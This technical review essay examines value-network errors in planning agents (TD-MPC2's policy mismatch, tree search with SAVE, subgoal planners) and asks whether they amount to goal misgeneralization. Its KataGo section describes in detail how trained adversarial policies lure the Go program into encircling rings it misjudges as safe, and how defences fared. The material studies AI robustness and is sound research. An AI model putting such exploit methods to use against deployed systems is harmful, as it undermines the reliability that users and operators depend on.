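In Sokoban, a value network could learn to count the boxes on targets as a proxy for progress, because in most solved puzzles a position with more boxes on targets is closer to the solution. In some puzzles, however, filling the nearest target first blocks the way to another. A planner that followed the count would efficiently fill that target anyway and then be unable to finish. The published results don't show that this happened. Small random errors would be enough to explain the collapse, because adjacent states differ so little in value.

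The results with the exact simulator are some evidence against a strong proxy in these tasks. Ngo and colleagues argued that a better transition model could make a planner with a biased evaluator pursue the wrong goal more competently. When the simulator replaced the learned model in ordinary tree search, reward mostly went up, and in the new mazes it declined at 3,125 simulations instead of 125. The evidence is weak because whatever had correlated with reward in training still did so in the new mazes. Food still earned points and ghosts were still dangerous, so a proxy could have continued to predict reward well.

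A decline in performance at large search budgets does not identify a proxy either. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) constructs a family of abstract two-player games in which deeper planning leads to worse decisions under a wide range of conditions, an effect researchers had described in the 1980s. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking how accurate a model's values are at each search depth, and warns that a biased value network can repeatedly lead the search to the same overrated branches. Checking by depth would show that the scores are wrong, but not what the overrated states have in common.

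The prior's protection may also fail in exactly the conditions where goals misgeneralize. In the experiments where the prior helped, the agent's usual actions were still good. If the reward moves, the prior still favours the actions that used to lead to it, so in a CoinRun level with a moved coin, most simulations would go right. The value network would be scoring the kind of path most common in its training, but its scores would be accurate only for levels where the coin was still at the end.

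The set-up of Hamrick and colleagues would allow a direct test, since it includes ten trained agents for most tasks and an exact simulator. An experimenter could record the states that breadth-first search chose, let the trained agent play on from each, and compare the true return with the value network's score. If the overrated states shared a visible feature, and agents trained with other random seeds overrated states with the same feature, that would suggest the value network had learned a proxy. The experimenter could then test whether the planner takes detours to reach states with that feature.

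## TD-MPC2: value estimates that the planner's own data do not correct

MuZero's policy prior steers the search away from states that the value network misjudges, so the agent seldom collects the data that would correct those estimates. TD-MPC2 has a related problem, but there the planner avoids actions that the policy prior would take. Its value network learns to predict how well the policy prior would do, while the planner chooses the agent's actions and therefore determines its training data.

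### One agent with two policies

TD-MPC2 samples and scores action sequences over several rounds, executes the first action of the resulting plan, and then plans again. The first round is centred on the plan from the previous decision, and each later round samples from a distribution set by a weighted average of the 64 best sequences from the round before. Only 24 of the 512 sequences come from the policy prior, so the agent can execute and store a different action from the one the prior would choose.

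The stored steps train the value network. For a step that earned reward r and led to state s′, the bootstrapped target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Here π(s′) is the action the policy prior would take next. The planner's next action does not appear in the target. Hansen and colleagues use the policy prior partly to save computation, since planning would take thousands of predictions for each target. The planner also scores a plan's last state using Q̂ for the action the policy prior would take there.

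The policy prior learns to choose actions with a high Q̂, so it tends to pick actions whose value the network overestimates. In ordinary actor-critic training, the agent then takes the overestimated action, and the lower-than-predicted return reduces the estimate. In TD-MPC2, the planner may choose a different action.

Suppose that in state s the policy prior would take action b. The network scores b at 5, but b makes the robot fall and earns nothing. The planner's lookahead predicts the fall, so the planner takes action a, which is worth 1. The agent records only what followed a, so no recorded step lowers the score of b. The target for the step that led to s still uses that score, which makes it 0.99 × 5, or 4.95. From three steps away, the planner also scores s at 5 and may head for it, then choose a again on arrival. The agent can therefore visit s many times without correcting the error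 that attracts it there.

Lin and colleagues call the difference between the two policies "policy mismatch." *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) attributes it to how the two are optimized. The policy prior improves through small gradient steps on the value network's scores, while the planner searches over whole action sequences, so they are unlikely to settle on the same solution, especially for robots with many joints.

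### Errors from 15% to 2,159%

Lin and colleagues measured the value network's error in four tasks. They compared its estimate at the start of an episode with the average discounted return of 100 episodes in which the policy prior acted without the planner, and averaged the results over three training runs. The network overestimated in every task:

| Task | Numbers per action | Value error |
|---|---|---|
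| Hopper-Stand (a one-legged robot) | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid slide (walking up and down slopes) | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid run | 61 | 2,159% |

An error of 231% means that the estimate was about 3.3 times the return. The errors occurred despite a safeguard in TD-MPC2, which trains five value networks and computes each target from the lower estimate of two networks chosen at random. In the harder tasks, the estimates did not get closer to the true values during training.

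These percentages are large for two reasons. The experimenters chose to measure at the start of the episode because errors pass backwards through the bootstrapped targets and accumulate there. The percentages are also relative to the policy prior's return, which can be tiny. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested TD-MPC2 on the same two humanoid tasks with and without its planner. The policy prior alone scored 8 on the run task and 14 on the slide task, while the planner scored 136 and 237.

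If those scores applied to Lin and colleagues' agents, the estimate for running would equal about 181 points, a third more than the planner earned. The estimate for the slide task would equal about 118, half of what the planner earned. This comparison is rough because the scores are undiscounted and come from other training runs, and scores differ widely between runs. Even so, the same estimate can evidently be far too high for the policy prior and too low for the planner.

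### Six states and an error that stays

The six-state example from Lin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how such an error can persist. Two of the states end the episode, and the agent can start on the left or on the right. The rewards are known, but the value network overrates one of the end states.

The following numbers are illustrative, except for the reward of 10, which is from the paper. The good end state is worth 2 and the bad one 0, but the network estimates the bad one's value at 5. From the left, the path to the good state passes through a state with a reward of 8, and the path to the bad state gives no reward on the way. From the right, the agent can step straight to either end state.

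| Start | Planner's score for the good end | Planner's score for the bad end | What the agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 + 2 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 10 |
| Right | 2 | 5 | 0 |

From the left, the planner makes the best choice every time, so it never visits the bad end state, whose estimated value stays at 5. When the agent later starts from the right, this error sends it to the bad end state. An agent that headed for the end state with the higher estimated value would have gone to the bad one immediately, received no reward, and learned that its true value is 0.

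The planner eventually learns, because its first attempt from the right reveals the error, so Lin and colleagues describe the effect as a delay in correction. The delay lasts until training includes a starting point from which the error matters. If the planner first encounters such a starting point after training, nothing corrects the error.

The greedy agent learns so quickly because the overrated state ends the episode, so the agent observes that state's true value when it arrives. In other states, the agent observes one reward and then relies on the network's estimate of the next state's value, which may also be wrong. The six-state example therefore makes greedy agents look better at correcting their value estimates than they often are.

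### How the errors could build up

Lin and colleagues think random variation in behaviour is very unlikely to take the agent to enough overrated states to correct its value estimates, because the errors build up over successive rounds of training. Their theorem bounds the gap between the planner's return and the policy prior's return in each round by a weighted sum of the transition model's error, the search's shortfall, the previous round's gap and the previous round's value error. In their account, value errors widen the gap, a wider gap goes with larger differences between the planner's actions and the policy prior's, and the data then cover even less of what the policy prior would do.

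The theorem is weaker than this account. With the system's settings of γ = 0.99 and H = 3, its upper limit on the next gap multiplies the previous gap by about 66 and the previous value error by about 13,000. No gap can exceed 100 times the largest single reward, so if the gap in one round is 2% of that maximum, the theorem's limit for the next round is already larger than any possible gap. An upper limit also cannot show that a gap will be large, although Lin and colleagues conclude that one can "always expect a relatively large performance gap". Like the H-step bound, the theorem assumes that the reward function is known.

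A second theorem shows that if the two policies earn different returns, there must be a state in which they assign different probabilities to some set of actions. At γ = 0.99, however, even the largest possible gap in returns guarantees a difference in probability of only half a percentage point.

Evidence for the build-up therefore has to come from experiments. On the humanoid run task, Lin and colleagues trained agents for two million steps with planners that looked either one or three steps ahead. With one step, the value error grew almost linearly, with no sign of levelling off. With three, it grew faster at first and then slowed, and the agent eventually earned more reward. This fits the theorem, in which the previous gap has a weight of 199 at one step and 66 at three, but the comparison covers only one task, and both agents greatly overestimated their returns.

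### Tying the policy to the data

Lin and colleagues' remedy changes how the policy prior learns. It now maximizes

$$\hat Q(s,a) \;-\; \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) \;+\; \beta\log\mu(a\mid s)$$

averaged over its own actions. The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second keeps some randomness in the policy. Both were already in TD-MPC2. In the new third term, μ is the distribution that the planner had settled on when it acted in state s, which the agent now stores with its data. The term penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to take.

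The change, which constrains the policy prior, takes fewer than ten lines of code. The constraint starts only once the value estimates reach a certain size, because applying it early sometimes stopped the agent from finding good behaviour. On one difficult humanoid task, this left the policy prior unconstrained for about the first 100,000 steps.

Value estimates came much closer to actual returns in all four tasks. Average final return more than doubled on a set of humanoid locomotion tasks, with five training runs for each. The gain was slight on seven dog and humanoid tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where three dog tasks improved significantly and the humanoid tasks hardly changed. Lin and colleagues noticed that their robots moved cautiously, while TD-MPC2's made exaggerated movements consistent with its inflated value estimates.

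The remedy does not teach the network that an overrated action is bad. In the earlier example, the policy prior would now choose something close to a, so the training targets would no longer include b's score of 5. The network might keep that score, because the agent still has no evidence to correct it.

In a further test on two tasks, the experimenters dropped the value term and trained the policy prior only to imitate the planner. This version did nearly as well as the full method, and they conclude that most of the benefit comes from staying close to the data. But imitating the planner also gives the agent a stronger policy, so the result does not show how much of the benefit comes from staying close to the data and how much from choosing better actions.

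The constraint has a weakness later in training. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) points out that the stored plans become outdated as the planner improves, which probably slows learning. Replanning in old states gives fresh targets, but these may include actions for which the transition model and value network have no data. *EfficientTDMPC* replans with an optional penalty on uncertain estimates. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) starts from Lin and colleagues' constraint and also changes the value network's targets and the value the planner gives to the last state of a plan.

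### Weak policies and estimates that are too low

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, attribute TD-MPC2's poor value estimates to weak policy learning. They compared the policy prior with the planner during training on three tasks. The two performed about equally well on Walker Run, which has a simple two-legged body, but on Humanoid Run and Dog Run the policy prior struggled to improve while the planner did well. The value network learns the value of the policy prior, so even a perfect estimate would predict how well a much weaker agent would do from the end of each plan.

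They also measured how much higher the planner's chosen sequence scored than the policy prior's suggestions, and this difference kept growing on the two harder tasks. The difference alone is weak evidence of better plans, because the scores come from the learned networks and a planner tends to choose plans that those networks score too highly. The returns earned in the environment are stronger evidence that the planner was better.

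BMPC trains the policy prior to imitate the planner and replans a small share of old states to keep the examples up to date. On seven difficult locomotion tasks, it reached 90% of the final score in 90,000 steps on average, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. In tests of partial versions on Dog Run and Humanoid Run, using the improved policy only to suggest plans did not help, but using it to compute the value network's targets did.

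Spieler and Behnke applied Lin and colleagues' measure to Dog Run, using 100 episodes and three training runs. They found that TD-MPC2 overestimated value early in training but underestimated it at the end, and that the errors were smaller than Lin and colleagues had reported. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the mechanism may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

In a separate test, TD-MPC2's value networks scored episodes played by BMPC's stronger policy. They scored these episodes too low, though they were fairly accurate for the episodes with lower returns. Networks from a version of TD-MPC2 trained without a planner did much worse, giving nearly the same value to every episode. The planner's data evidently contained information about good behaviour that the policy prior alone would not have produced.

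*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares value estimates with the return of the policy that collected the data. For TD-MPC2, that policy is the planner. The paper reports that adding a planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts on its policy alone, caused overestimation in nearly every environment and harmed performance. TD-MPC2 overestimated considerably less overall, but its error remained high in five environments where its policy prior did better than its planner.

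| Study | Tasks | What the estimate is compared with | Result for TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Hopper, dog and two humanoid tasks | Return of the policy prior | Too high, by 15% to 2,159% |
| Spieler and Behnke, own policy | Dog Run | Return measured by Lin and colleagues' method | Too high early, too low late |
| Spieler and Behnke, BMPC's policy | Dog Run | Return of BMPC's policy | Too low |
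| *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Several locomotion tasks | Return of the planner | Still high where planning hurt |
| Wang and colleagues | Walker, Humanoid and Dog Run | No return; the policy prior's performance is compared with the planner's | Policy prior far behind on the two harder tasks |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing value estimates with different scores. On Dog Run, Spieler and Behnke reported scores of 89 for TD-MPC2's policy prior, 358 for its planner and 670 for BMPC's policy. A value estimate equivalent to a score of 200 would be more than twice the policy prior's score, but 44% below the planner's and 70% below that of BMPC's policy. The low estimates for BMPC's policy therefore do not contradict Lin and colleagues.

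The other Dog Run result partly conflicts with Lin and colleagues' findings, because it uses the same measure and the sign of the error changes late in training. Their closest task is Dog-Trot, which has the same body but requires a different speed. Each result is based on three training runs, and the planner's score on Dog Run varied greatly between runs (358 ± 228). Both groups would need to measure the same tasks to show whether the difference comes from the task or from chance.

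Lin and colleagues explain value estimates that are wrong for the policy prior, and Wang and colleagues explain estimates that may be right for it but of little use to the planner, so the two explanations are compatible. Spieler and Behnke's version without a planner supports both. It had no mismatch and small value errors, but it performed worse because its training data contained little good behaviour.

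None of these studies shows goal misgeneralization. The agents faced the same tasks they had trained on, and nobody identified a feature that the overrated actions shared. A simpler explanation is that the policy prior picks actions whose values the network happens to overestimate, and the targets then spread those errors to earlier states.

### When the search finds the error and training ignores it

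Tree search has a similar problem. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst et al., 2019) describes an agent whose value network recommends an action. The search tries this action in a simulator and finds that it earns less than predicted, so the agent takes another. Training then discards the search's result for the first action and updates the network only on the action the agent took, so the first action keeps its high score.

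They tested this on tasks in which an agent stacks blocks, such as covering obstacles without touching them. The agent used an exact simulator, had up to tens of thousands of possible actions in each state, and ran 10 simulations per decision in training. In one version, its value network learned only from executed actions. That agent's performance dropped drastically without search at test time, which suggests that search had been compensating for poor value estimates. Search with about as many simulations as in training recovered much of the lost performance, but using more simulations gave worse results in two of the three tasks. The paper attributes this to the search using the same poor estimates for the states at the ends of its simulated paths.

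Their remedy, called SAVE, also trains the value network to match the search's estimates for all the actions at the current state. If the search finds that an action is worse than predicted, the network's score for it falls even if the agent never took it. SAVE earned higher rewards than the other agents on all three tasks. The training matches the relative scores of the actions rather than their exact values. This worked better, perhaps because 10 simulations give only noisy estimates.

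In the earlier TD-MPC2 example, the same idea would let the planner's prediction of a fall lower the score of b. But SAVE's experiments used an exact simulator, whereas TD-MPC2 would have to rely on its learned model for an action it has no data on. In experiments by He and colleagues, MuZero's model was least accurate for such actions. Hamrick and colleagues expect SAVE to work with learned models too, but suggest giving the search's estimates less weight when model error is high.

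### When acting on a wrong score corrects it

An agent that acts on its own scores tends to correct them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this the self-correcting property of Q-learning, in which a network scores actions and the agent usually takes the highest-scoring one. *DisCor* (2020) calls it corrective feedback and shows that it can fail even without a planner. After an action, the agent observes only a reward and a new state, not the action's true value, so the training target depends on its estimate of the new state's value. If the scores for both the action and the new state are too high, the target may leave the mistake uncorrected.

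A planner adds other ways for the correction to fail. Lookahead may keep the agent away from the overrated state, as in the six-state example. This is harmless while lookahead outweighs the error, but the error stays uncorrected and can mislead the agent in situations where lookahead no longer outweighs it. The agent may also reach the state without taking the action whose score is wrong, as when TD-MPC2 keeps choosing a over b.

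Planning can also speed up correction. A planner that overrates a state beyond its lookahead will travel towards it, much as a greedy agent would, and its search can bring it to good states that the policy prior would never reach. The random variation in TD-MPC2's sampled actions also helps, but it mostly produces actions near the one the planner chose. With 61 numbers per action, it leaves many of the policy prior's choices untried.

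Correcting a learned proxy also requires the environment to return rewards that conflict with the wrong score, which CoinRun's training levels never did. Adding levels where the coin was moved helped the CoinRun policy, but it might help a planner less.

Suppose the corridor agent has a correct reward predictor, a value network that predicts a reward at the wall, and four steps of lookahead. Some training levels move the coin, but always to within four steps of the start. The planner finds the coin within its lookahead, and the episode ends when the agent takes it. The agent never reaches the wall without receiving a reward, so no recorded step directly contradicts the wall's high value. A greedy agent would have run to the wall and received no reward there. If a later level puts the coin five steps away, on the opposite side from the wall, the planner heads for the wall.

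Training would therefore have to include some levels with coins beyond the planner's lookahead, or some episodes that start at the bare wall. But the network may generalize well enough to lower the wall's value without such data.

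## KataGo: encircled groups that the value network thinks are safe

TD-MPC2's value errors lasted because its planner avoided the actions that would have exposed them. KataGo, an open-source Go program first published in 2019, keeps an error because it learns by playing against itself, and its training opponent therefore makes the same mistake. An opponent that researchers trained to look for KataGo's mistakes beat it in nearly every game, although that opponent loses to human amateurs.

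KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go instead of a learned transition model, so a bad move must come from the value network, the policy prior or too little search.

### Liberties, eyes and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty and removes its stones from the board. At the end, each player scores the points that their stones occupy or enclose, so losing a large group usually decides the game.

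A group is permanently safe if it has two eyes, which are separate empty points inside it. An opponent's stone in one eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye is open, so the opponent can never fill both. A surrounded group without two eyes can still survive by capturing one of the groups around it first. The side with fewer liberties usually loses this race, so playing Go well depends on counting liberties correctly.

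### How the attack works

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against the strongest one available, and finally against that version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

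A typical game starts badly for the adversary. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The adversary then sets up a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with stones that form a ring. Next, the adversary surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the adversary's stones inside it, which have few liberties, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game KataGo predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and the prediction often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

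The adversary beats KataGo despite playing Go poorly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it earned roughly a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public server. The attack does not depend on a particular sequence of moves. The team's expert learned it from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

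### Results by search budget

Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a simpler adversary, which tricked KataGo into passing its turn too soon. When both players pass, the game ends, and KataGo was behind on points at that moment. They then wrote a rule into KataGo that stops it from passing while a pass could change the result. They trained the ring adversary against this protected version and tested it against both versions:

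| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Protected | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Protected | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unprotected | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unprotected | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unprotected | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

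The last two rows are best compared with the 97.3% against the same unprotected version. More search helps KataGo, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. With 50 games, each percentage has a margin of error of around 13 points, so the fall from 82% to 72% could be due to chance. KataGo also ran its ten-million-visit search on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits.

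The adversary's own mistakes also make search look more helpful to KataGo than it is. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and this prediction gets worse as KataGo searches more. In one set of games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine of 50. The expert found that in five of those losses, the adversary had trapped a ring and was winning, then made a mistake that let the ring escape. KataGo had therefore reached a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games. When the adversary simulated some of KataGo's search, it found the winning move in all five positions.

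### Why a longer search helps only partly

Search easily fixes KataGo's vulnerability to the passing trick. Without search, KataGo fell for the trick in 99.9% of games, and after its last move it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. With 32 or more visits, it no longer fell for it. Two consecutive passes end the game, so a search that looks two moves ahead reaches a real result, which outweighs the value network's estimate.

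Wang and colleagues compared 25 games that KataGo had lost with little search and 25 that it had lost with ten million visits, counting the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the adversary captured its encircled group. The average was 6.4 moves in the low-search games and 8.4 in the high-search games. If ten moves looked plausible at every turn, there would be a million possible lines of six moves and a hundred million of eight. Tree search does not examine every line, but two extra moves can still add a lot of work. The adversary had trained against opponents with a lot of search, and it seems to have learned to set traps that take more moves to complete.

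The value network gives similar, wrong scores to most positions on the way to the capture, and as with MuZero, averaging does not remove an error that the scores share. At the simulated opponent's turns, KataGo's search favours the moves that the same network scores lowest for KataGo. Because the network rates the ring as safe, attacking it looks like a waste of moves, so the search spends few visits on the attack that is coming.

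To measure how much search KataGo would have needed, the expert chose ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each the last point at which it could still have won. KataGo had used 1,600 visits per move in these games and chosen a losing move in all ten positions. With 50,000 visits it ranked a winning move first in five of them, and with 500,000 in eight. It had lost these games to an earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The fully trained adversary beat KataGo with a million visits, and in five positions from those games KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

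This test is stronger evidence than the win rates that search helps, because it starts from a ring that is already in danger. A higher win rate could mean only that longer search makes KataGo less likely to form rings. The test also shows why search is not a practical fix, since an opponent that trains against a given amount of search can find positions that need more.

### Counting liberties around a ring

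KataGo misjudges the ring itself. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate maps of the board that the layer computes) differed sharply. The same channels had also changed in a version of the network that KataGo's developers later trained on ring positions. These channels are evidently linked to the error, but the comparisons do not show what they compute.

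David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in a 2023 LessWrong comment, where he identifies himself as "KataGo author". *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) cites the comment under the username polytope and also attributes it to KataGo's developer.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information to a point on the board only from its immediate neighbours. Wu compares this to "a game of telephone". To count a group's liberties, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west. This works for a group that branches like a tree, because each total eventually reaches an end. In a ring, the totals can keep circulating and include the same liberties more than once.

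For example, suppose a ring of 20 stones has six liberties. After 20 steps, a stone has received a count of about six from each direction, or 12 in total. After 40 steps, it has about 24. If the group outside the ring has eight liberties, the ring will lose the race, but by the network's count it will win easily.

Wu reports that KataGo's misjudgement disappears if someone edits the position to break the ring, even when the opponent's inner group stays surrounded. One reader doubted Wu's explanation because KataGo does solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this success supports the explanation, since the failures occur only when there is a large ring. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, don't cause these failures because a few layers can recognise them and they occur in nearly every game.

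Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe probably occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A counting method that fails only on those rings would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so training would do little to replace it with a more complicated one. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, a convolutional network combined with scarce data.

Self-play probably makes the scarcity worse. If KataGo's opponent in training also rates the ring as safe, the opponent has no reason to surround it, and the game ends without revealing the error. Wu also tested three other programs trained in a similar way, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. All of them badly misjudged ring positions, so random scoring error is a very unlikely cause.

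### Training on ring positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

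Tseng and colleagues repeated the attack on two later networks. Against the one from December 2023, an adversary that again built rings won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another adversary instead got KataGo to give up two stones and then be unable to take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched longer.

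The developers added positions from both attacks to the training games. Against the network from May 2024, the ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the two-stone attack stopped working at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary, starting from an older one. It used larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training took less than 1% of the compute used to train the KataGo network.

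Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence. Starting from the 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final network lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, but a ninth-round adversary that it had not trained against beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

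| KataGo network | Defence | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A year of ring positions in self-play | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | More ring positions, including those from newer attacks | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Training games against each new adversary | 59% | 42% |

The table's rows involve different adversaries, so they do not show that the May 2024 network was easier to beat than its predecessor. Tseng and colleagues tried the May 2024 adversary on the December 2023 network, and it won 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network did. An adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on how vulnerable a network is.

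Repeated training gave some protection. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against the nine-round network without access to the earlier rounds. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary's success had extended quickly from low to high search budgets, but theirs did not. They might have improved at high budgets with more training, since the original adversary also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly improved.

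Training the nine adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the nine defences, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from. After nine rounds, the network was also somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the 2022 version at 4,096 visits.

People find all these rings equally easy to handle, because the right response is always to capture the stones inside before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo learned to respond to the rings it trained on, but it did not respond reliably to rings with a different size or inner group. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the mistake. Go needs much more varied counterexamples, because each combination of ring, inner group and surrounding stones can lead to a different capturing race.

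These results cover networks up to May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks that month, and Tseng and colleagues did not test them.

### A network without convolutions

If convolutions cause the error, a network that connects distant points directly might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which can pass information between any two parts of the board in a single layer. They trained the new network from scratch through self-play, and estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

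A ring adversary beat this program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against the program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The program also misjudged a ring that Tseng and colleagues built on an 11 by 11 board, where distances are short. They conclude that convolutions are not the cause and that self-play is a likely remaining candidate.

The result weakens the part of Wu's explanation about network architecture but fits the part about rings being rare in training. A transformer can compare distant stones, but if rings almost never occur in its games, it need not learn a count that works for them and could learn a shortcut similar to the convolutional network's. Wu had written that a transformer might or might not have the same weakness.

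The experiment also has limits. The adversary used almost five times as much computing as the program it beat, whereas the successful adversaries against KataGo's official networks used 6% to 14% as much as their targets. The transformer had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the error. They also mention a separate study in which a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers did better on ring positions but remained vulnerable.

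### Who builds the ring

The planners in earlier sections reached misjudged states through their own search, but in these games an opponent deliberately steers KataGo into them. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had previously exploited this weakness, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. An ordinary opponent would seldom create the position by accident.

The outcome still depends on KataGo's own moves, because the opponent cannot place KataGo's stones. In one game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, the expert reached a position where completing the ring was KataGo's best move. KataGo lost because it did not protect the ring afterwards, when the value network still scored it as safe.

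Other programs have different playing habits, which may make rings more or less likely to form. The original adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though both programs misjudge rings when they occur. Wu thinks these habits may partly explain the low win rates, but he gives more weight to the adversary's training, which was only against KataGo.

### A wrong goal or a wrong idea of safety?

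KataGo's training reward was correct because it came from winning. The value network learned a proxy for a group's safety that works in almost every ordinary game but fails in the new conditions that ring-shaped groups create. This is goal misgeneralization only if KataGo pursues a wrong goal when it leaves the ring undefended.

There is a reasonable case that KataGo's failure is goal misgeneralization. If the rules of Go prevented anyone from capturing a ring, KataGo's play against the adversary would be excellent, because it takes points elsewhere instead of wasting moves on a group that needs no defence. KataGo seems to pursue victory in that other game capably, which fits Langosco and colleagues' definition if the result of the altered game counts as the different reward. It also partly meets Shah and colleagues' extra requirement, the ability to achieve the intended goal, since it often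 finds the saving move when it searches longer, and its opponent is weak.

This reading is weak because it could turn almost any false belief into a goal. A traveller who misreads the timetable and misses a train behaves like someone whose goal was to catch a train at the wrong time, but it is simpler to say that the traveller wanted the real train and was mistaken about when it left. Likewise, KataGo plays to win by the real rules, but its value network wrongly rates some encircled groups as safe.

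The effect of search supports this simpler description, though not conclusively. More search made the corridor planner with the wrong reward predictor fail more often, whereas it makes KataGo defend the ring more often, because the search reaches positions where the capture has happened and the real rules determine the score. But a longer search also corrected the corridor planner whose only fault was in its value network. Improvement with search therefore suggests that the final reward is right, but it doesn't rule out a proxy in the value network that the planner pursues when it searches only a short way ahead.

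A better test is whether the planner steers toward the overrated feature. A planner with the CoinRun critic would probably travel to the wall, but KataGo seldom builds large, vulnerable rings unless an opponent lures it into one. If KataGo estimated a higher chance of winning with a ring than in other good positions, rings should have been common in its self-play training data.

The weakness is therefore better described as a capability failure that comes from a learned proxy in the value network. The failure is unusual because KataGo remains far stronger than any human in the rest of the game, and an opponent can cause it at will. An experimenter could test this classification by giving KataGo positions with two equally good moves, only one of which completes a ring, where the opponent cannot surround the ring. A consistent preference for completing the ring would be evidence that KataGo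 pursues the proxy as well as relying on it.

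## Planners that set their own subgoals

KataGo searches move by move, but many planners for long tasks first choose an intermediate state, or subgoal, and then look for actions that reach it. This shortens the search because the planner compares a few distant states instead of every step. It also adds a source of error, since a subgoal can score well even if the agent cannot reach it.

### Where subgoals come from and what scores them

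One design uses a second transition model to search for subgoals. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a low-level model predicts the results of ordinary actions, and a high-level model predicts the result of a macro-action, a learned code for a long sequence of ordinary actions. The planner searches for macro-actions whose predicted final state is close to the goal, and the predicted states along the way become subgoals. A low-level planner then searches for ordinary actions that reach the first subgoal. Imagined states are scored by the distance between their internal codes and the goal's.

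Other planners use a generator, a network that proposes subgoals directly. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues, 2021) scores each proposal with a value network that estimates how many steps remain to the solution. Skipper and LEAP, two planners tested in grid worlds, also estimate how far apart the subgoals are for the agent. These distances help show whether a subgoal is feasible, because an unreachable one should appear infinitely far away.

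### Comparing states four steps apart

Czechowski and colleagues tested Subgoal Search on Sokoban, the Rubik's Cube and proofs of mathematical inequalities, using exact rules instead of a learned transition model. Best-first search, which always continues from the highest-scoring state found so far, solved nearly every Rubik's Cube with subgoals and fewer than 10% without them. One explanation they propose is that subgoals make errors in the value network matter less.

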